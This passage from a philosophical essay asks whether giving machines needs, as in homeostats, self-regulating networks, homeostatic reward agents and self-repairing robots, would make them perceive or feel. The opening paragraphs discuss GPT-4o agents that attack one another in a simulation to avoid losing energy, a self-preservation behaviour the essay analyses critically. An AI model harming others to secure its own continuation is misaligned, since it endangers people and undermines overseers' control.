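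If that explanation is right, the tendency is still derived, because it came from training on what people wrote. The prompt also contributed a good deal by mentioning dying, describing killing for energy, and requesting each agent's "thoughts and feelings". Adding a sentence that described the situation as a game made GPT-4o mostly stop attacking, an effect it wouldn't have on a starving animal.

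GPT-4o's own existence wasn't at risk, because the model kept running on the company's servers when an agent's energy ran out. The agent's existence was at risk, but only because the researchers wrote a rule that removed agents when their energy reached zero. The agents didn't use the energy for anything, so without that rule they would have carried on as before. By contrast, a bacterium that runs out of energy dies because it can no longer repair its membrane or make proteins.

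## Could a machine be given needs of its own, and would it then perceive?

Several researchers have tried to tie a machine's needs more closely to the way it works than Masumori and Ikegami did. If any of their machines had an intrinsic drive, the machine premise would be false, and we could ask whether the drive also made the machine perceive.

### Ashby's homeostat

The psychiatrist Ross Ashby thought that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps certain *essential variables*, such as blood oxygen, within the limits for survival. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (Santos, Husbands and Froese, 2010) summarises the mechanism he proposed. When an essential variable crosses a limit, the animal's internal organisation keeps changing until the variable is back within its limits.

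In 1948 Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine that worked this way, built from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units. Each unit had a magnet that moved a vane through a trough of water, and the vane's position set the current that went to the other three units, so pushing one vane disturbed them all. If a vane strayed too far, a switch moved its unit to the next of 25 random settings. The British Library (2016) explains that the units kept stepping through their settings until all the vanes came to rest. There were 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations, and nobody had to choose one for the machine.

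The homeostat could find a new balance even after Ashby reversed some of its connections. But it detected only the positions of its own vanes, and failing to find a balance did it no harm. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed.

### A robot with its eyes swapped

People who wear spectacles that swap left and right reach the wrong way at first, but they adjust with practice. Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), looked for the same effect in simulated robots that steered towards lights:

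1. A program bred the robots over many generations. It favoured those that reached a series of lights and also kept the activity of their artificial neurons within set limits.
2. Whenever a neuron's activity went outside the limits, its connections began to change.
3. Di Paolo then swapped left and right in the robots' vision. They stopped reaching the lights, and in most cases this also pushed neurons outside their limits.
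4. After a long period of failure, the robots adapted to the swap and approached the lights again.

The robots also recovered from large changes to the strength of their sensors and motors. Santos and colleagues point out that selection hadn't prepared the robots for swapped vision, because all their ancestors had normal vision. O'Regan and Noë would presumably say that the robots had lost and regained part of seeing itself, since they had relearned how their movements changed what they sensed.

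But the limits on a neuron's activity have nothing to do with light, so a robot's neurons could in principle settle down while it drove away from every lamp. Settling down tended to restore the right behaviour only because the breeding program had selected for both together. Di Paolo called the results preliminary and listed several unanswered questions.

Santos and colleagues swapped the sensors back and forth every 250 seconds throughout each robot's 15,000-second lifetime. They bred robots to fail with swapped sensors in the first half of their lives and succeed in the second, so here selection also produced the ability to adapt. The best robot eventually approached lights with either arrangement, and its neurons no longer had to leave their limits when it switched between the two. Instability had driven the learning, but the robot could later use its sensors correctly without that instability.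 If animals are similar, their needs could matter a great deal for learning to perceive, but not be part of perceiving.

These robots only detect. Each sensor's signal depends on its distance from the light, and nothing in the robot resembles perceptual constancy.

In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) later asked whether a robot's needs have to concern its body, and considered whether habits could have an identity beyond that of the organism. A habit keeps itself going in a way, because each repetition makes the next one more likely, and it fades with disuse. A robot with habits would then have something to lose even without a metabolism. However, a habit can sustain itself without helping its owner survive, as smoking does.

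### Robots that can be hurt

Man and Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers should make robots vulnerable on purpose. As Science News describes the proposal, a robot made of soft material full of sensors could detect a cut that threatened its insides and start to repair it. A neural network would relate what was happening around the robot to its internal condition. Man and Damasio expect such a robot to find its own ways of protecting itself, instead of relying on a list of responses from its designers. They call its registering of its own condition an artificial equivalent of feeling. (To keep people safe from self-protecting robots, they would also give the robots empathy.)

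Vulnerability alone isn't a need, since a balloon is vulnerable too. The important part of the proposal is that the robot would register damage and act on it. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, defines *self-concern* as a system's tendency, when something disturbs it, to bring about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance. Sims argues that in living things this requires at least three features:

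- The system takes in energy and controls how it uses it.
- The parts of its body that meet the world carry information about the outside and the inside at once. A fingertip on a hot pan, for example, registers both the pan and the state of the skin.
- Its parts exist within larger parts and share their fate to some degree.

A soft robot could easily have the second feature. The third is harder because a motor from a wrecked robot will usually work in another robot, although a transplanted kidney will usually work in another body too.

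Sims imagines a robot that correctly identifies threatening dogs 99 percent of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. Sims says the robot lacks something central to intelligence, which is fair, but this criticism is about what the robot does after it identifies the dog. Sims goes further and says that without self-concern, the information in a machine has meaning only for us. This is the enactivist's view of accuracy again, and the example doesn't support it, because the robot's mistakes in the other 1 percent of cases would be about dogs whether or not it ran away from them.

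### A network that feeds on digits

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried the idea in software. They trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits and made the digits affect its *learning rate*, which sets how much each example changes the network. The network learns slowly if the rate is too low and keeps overwriting what it has learned if the rate is too high.

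At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program did the following:

1. The network classified a digit. The digits 5 to 9 could raise the learning rate by a fixed step, and the digits 0 to 4 could lower it. If the rate started at 0.005, for example, a step was 0.0005.
2. The program simulated what would happen at the old rate and at the new one, by training on recent images at each rate and checking how many it got right.
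3. If the new rate did better, the network "ingested" the digit and its rate changed. Otherwise it rejected the digit and kept its old rate.

Meanwhile the team kept swapping labels. After one swap, every 0 counted as a "nine" and every 9 as a "zero", which also reversed the two digits' effects on the learning rate.

With no swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was slightly behind, and stayed close up to about 10 swaps in each pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the fixed-rate network fell to near chance (about 10 percent for ten digits), while the self-regulating network kept improving. Man and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing exact figures. They got similar results with pictures of clothing. When calm periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps, the self-regulating network did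 best on average, but it kept its learning rate high after the swaps subsided, which probably made it less accurate in the calm periods.

Man and colleagues conclude that making a learner vulnerable can help it adapt. The experiment doesn't really show this, because the program chose between two learning rates by trying both on recent labelled images. It could have done the same without any edible digits, by periodically trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate. The comparison networks didn't test rates this way, since one kept its rate fixed and the other changed it at random. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their design with standard methods of adjusting the learning rate.

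The network is also less vulnerable than their description suggests. They write that misidentifying a digit can lead the network to mispredict its effect, but in their pseudocode the learning rate changes according to how the network classifies the digit. A network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 therefore gets the effect of an 8, whereas an animal that eats a poisonous berry is poisoned even if it took the berry to be edible.

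The experiment also provides little evidence about perception. Swapping labels changes the correct name for a shape but not the shape itself. Someone who learned that "nine" was now the word for 0 would still see the same oval.

Later work on homeostasis in networks has often had engineering aims. For example, *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026) cites *Need is All You Need*, but judging by its title, its aims are efficiency and robustness rather than feeling.

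### When a meal is a punishment

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the designer usually decides what earns a reward. In 2014 the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed calculating the reward from the state of the body instead. With a single need, the simplest version of their rule is

reward = distance from the set point before − distance from the set point after

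Suppose an animal is 4 units short of energy and eats a meal worth 3. It is then 1 unit short, so the reward is 4 − 1 = 3. If the animal isn't short of energy, the same meal takes it 3 units past the set point, and the reward is 0 − 3 = −3, which is a punishment. At a deficit of 1.5 the meal is neutral, because the animal ends up as far above the set point as it was below. Keramati and Gutkin's full formula covers several needs at once and can make the same meal more rewarding the hungrier the animal is.

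A reward for returning to a target internal state describes appetite much better than a fixed reward for food would. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, make it part of a general design for artificial agents. The agent gets an internal state that is separate from its surroundings, changes less than they do, and is the source of its rewards. They expect the design to be useful for transport, manufacturing and even financial modelling. A trading program could have a cash balance in place of an animal's blood sugar and get a reward for returning to its target balance, though few people would say it was ever hungry.

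The rule also takes for granted that the agent knows what is in front of it. To calculate the reward that a loaf would bring, the agent needs an estimate of how much energy the loaf contains, so it has to distinguish loaves from stones first. The rule then gives the value of the loaf at that moment, which changes with the deficit although the loaf doesn't. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, puts the two in the same order. Page counts evaluating things as good or bad among six basic operations of any adaptive system, but says that evaluation presupposes sensation. (By "sensation" Page means turning energy from the environment into an internal signal, which is closer to detection than to representation.)

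An enactivist could answer that a system may learn to distinguish loaves from stones *because* loaves bring rewards. That is plausible, but the reward doesn't have to come from a need. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind described a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. It had to pick out whatever on the screen affected its score, but it didn't need the score to keep running.

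### The agent that can be wrong about itself

In 2026, Solms and colleagues described an agent with three needs, which they insist it must not simply add up. If an animal in a burning building is 8/10 overheated and 8/10 suffocated, its "total need" isn't 16/20, because it would still suffocate if it dealt only with the heat. So the agent has to pick the need that matters most, given its other needs and what its surroundings offer, and leave the rest to routine.

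The agent also has limited access to its own state. Other parts of the program simulate its body and surroundings and pass it only a few observations. It has to infer its condition from these, so it can be mistaken about its own body.

This makes it possible to adapt a test from research on animals. Zebrafish return to a place where they have had cocaine, although cocaine meets no nutritional need, and many scientists take this as a sign that the fish like how it feels. At a conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu in 2024, the invited experts chose this *hedonic place preference* test in a straw poll as the most convincing single test. Solms and colleagues explain how it would work for their agent:

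1. The agent learns that certain signals go with something that meets one of its needs.
2. The researchers then produce the same signals in a place where nothing meets the need.
3. Near that place, the agent infers that it has a chance to meet the need, gives the need priority, and keeps going back.
4. The need goes on growing until it outweighs the misleading signals.

The third and fourth steps are predictions. The paper discusses "putative results" and describes how readers will object "if it works", but it doesn't report running the test.

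Solms and colleagues don't think passing the test would prove much. A program with a faulty sensor that registered cocaine as food would also keep going back to it, with no uncertainty and no feeling. Adler's mutant bacteria likewise swam towards galactose that they couldn't use. Solms and colleagues therefore argue from the mechanism that an agent acting on its own uncertain estimate of how well it is surviving has a point of view, and that its changing uncertainty is what it feels.

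But a weather service also estimates the state of the atmosphere from limited readings, and its estimates are uncertain and sometimes wrong. Solms and colleagues would say that nothing is good or bad for a weather service. So their case depends on two claims, that the agent's needs are real and that real needs are felt under these conditions. The second claim is the theory they hope to test.

Their design is more helpful for understanding perceptual representation. The agent acts on estimates of its surroundings and its body, and it can misrepresent both because the estimates can differ from the facts. They could still differ if the agent had no needs and its job was to deliver parcels.

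### Are these needs real?

Man and colleagues object that in earlier work, designers told a system to keep some arbitrary value within a range and labelled the value "homeostatic". A critic can make the same objection to the digits Man and colleagues used, since they decided that an 8 would be a stimulant, or to the needs of Solms's agent.

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, dispute the more general claim that only living things have motives of their own. They argue that a simple organism such as a bacterium does whatever its state and the forces of nature make it do, much as a program follows its rules. They see no reason why meaning couldn't develop in programs if it could evolve from such organisms. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks following rules excludes having motives, but a weak one to Jonas, who thought a bacterium differs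 from a program because its activity keeps it in existence.

Botelho and colleagues' own program begins with no notion of goals. It observes its actions, such as moving blocks, and infers what goals they could serve. It can then tell which events help or hinder those goals. Botelho and colleagues call this a *cold* concern, meaning that the program has information that something matters but no feeling about it. They admit that a system can see itself as having goals when it has none, so the program may have only a theory that it has goals.

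A physical example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel answers the objection that nothing real is at stake in a simulation. In *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (The Splintered Mind, 2026), he imagines a solar-powered robot that seeks out sunlight, monitors its parts for defects, orders replacements and installs them. Schwitzgebel presents it as a challenge to Seth, who had suggested that consciousness might require autopoiesis, or self-production, which standard AI systems lack. The robot regenerates its own components and maintains a boundary, so it seems to meet the definition of autopoiesis at least minimally.

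Seth replied that the robot depends on its surroundings for ready-made components. A robot that could make its own parts from generic materials might truly be autopoietic, Seth said, but it would also be much closer to a living thing than any existing machine.

Schwitzgebel answers that this is a matter of degree. People can't make all their own components either, and must get some amino acids and vitamins from food. The robot does a little manufacturing when it assembles a new leg. He therefore suggests a spectrum from systems that barely maintain themselves to those that build themselves at many levels, including their own chemicals, with "semi-biological" machines in the middle.

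The comparison with food slightly overstates the robot's similarity to an animal, because an amino acid is more like a screw than a leg. But some animals do use ready-made parts. Certain sea slugs eat relatives of jellyfish and keep their stinging cells intact for their own defence. The slug makes nearly all the rest of its body, whereas the robot makes almost none of its own, but as Schwitzgebel says, that is a difference of degree.

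Differences of degree can still matter a great deal, so a defender of the perception premise could say that the solar robot has only a very slight drive of its own and therefore perceives only very slightly. This is consistent, but the defender would have to give up the claim that machines have no such drive at all. The view also has the odd consequence that if the robot learned to make its own screws, it would represent the sun to a slightly greater degree, even though its cameras had not changed.

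Solms and colleagues quote Seth as allowing that a robot's need for energy and structural integrity could give it real homeostasis, though not autopoiesis. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, another commentary on Seth, Kleiner thinks that engineers could soon build most of the properties that supposedly set living systems apart. On Kleiner's view, biological naturalists can either pick a definite property and risk having to accept that near-future machines qualify, or keep picking whatever machines lack at the time. Anyone who says that machines lack a "real" drive faces much the same choice, and should say in advance what a machine would have to do to have one.

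According to The Splintered Mind, Rosa Cao and her co-authors Gottlieb and Moore propose that consciousness requires evaluative states that are internalised and integrated, a requirement that doesn't mention self-production. Roughly, the system itself must hold the standards by which things go well or badly for it, and its evaluations must work together. The digit-reading network would hardly qualify, since only one learning rate is at stake for it. Solms's agent comes closer, because it weighs three needs against each other.

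Schwitzgebel doubts that this would exclude machines for long. A robot that dealt with complicated situations outdoors might correct its deviations from a goal, represent that it was doing so, and balance many factors at once. He also asks why consciousness should require valuing things instead of only registering them. He says that it might, but that nobody has rigorously defended the requirement.

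### Would needs make a machine perceive?

Suppose engineers gave the robot that packs car parts a need. It would get electricity and spare parts only in exchange for the parts it packs, and it would shut down permanently if it failed too often. Its cameras and vision system would stay the same.

When the robot misjudges where a part is, its hand misses the part, as it did before the change. Now the robot also loses some electricity. If it misrepresents the part now, it is hard to see why it didn't before.

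A defender can reasonably object that nobody expects a machine to perceive just because a need was added after it was built. An animal's senses develop in a body that is already maintaining itself. Man and colleagues say that sense-data "become meaningful" when they bear on the upkeep of the system that does the sensing, and perhaps this has to be so from the start. In a better experiment, researchers could train two robots from scratch with the same cameras, one to keep itself running and the other to do a job, and then test both for size and colour constancy. If only the first robot developed constancies, that would be evidence that representation depends on need.

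Existing machines give some reason to doubt that perception depends on having needs. The models that did best on Sun and colleagues' tests of constancy had no bodies to maintain. Machines with something like needs, such as Di Paolo's robots with their light sensors or a network that reads digits, have so far been much poorer perceivers. This is probably because the researchers were trying to build different things, not because needs interfere with perception.

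Needs would change what a machine does with its perceptions. A robot low on charge might search for sunlight and ignore everything else, so it would also perceive different things. A need could also lead a machine to make distinctions that nobody had thought of training it to make. These are good reasons to build machines with needs, but they concern which things a machine perceives and how it responds to them.

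Conscious perception is different because its missing ingredient could be feeling, which the theories of Solms and Damasio connect with need. Solms and colleagues also point out that a line soon fades from view if an apparatus keeps its image perfectly still on the retina. They think this suggests that conscious perception and affect both consist of felt uncertainty, since a perfectly predictable line leaves nothing to be uncertain about. But cells in the visual system respond less and less to light that doesn't change, which could explain the fading without any feeling, and uncertainty about a line isn't a bodily need anyway.

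Solms and colleagues concede that it is "by no means obvious" how feelings such as pain and fright could have led to experiences with no apparent feeling in them, such as seeing blue. So even if their agent felt something like hunger, we couldn't yet tell from their theory whether anything looked blue to it.
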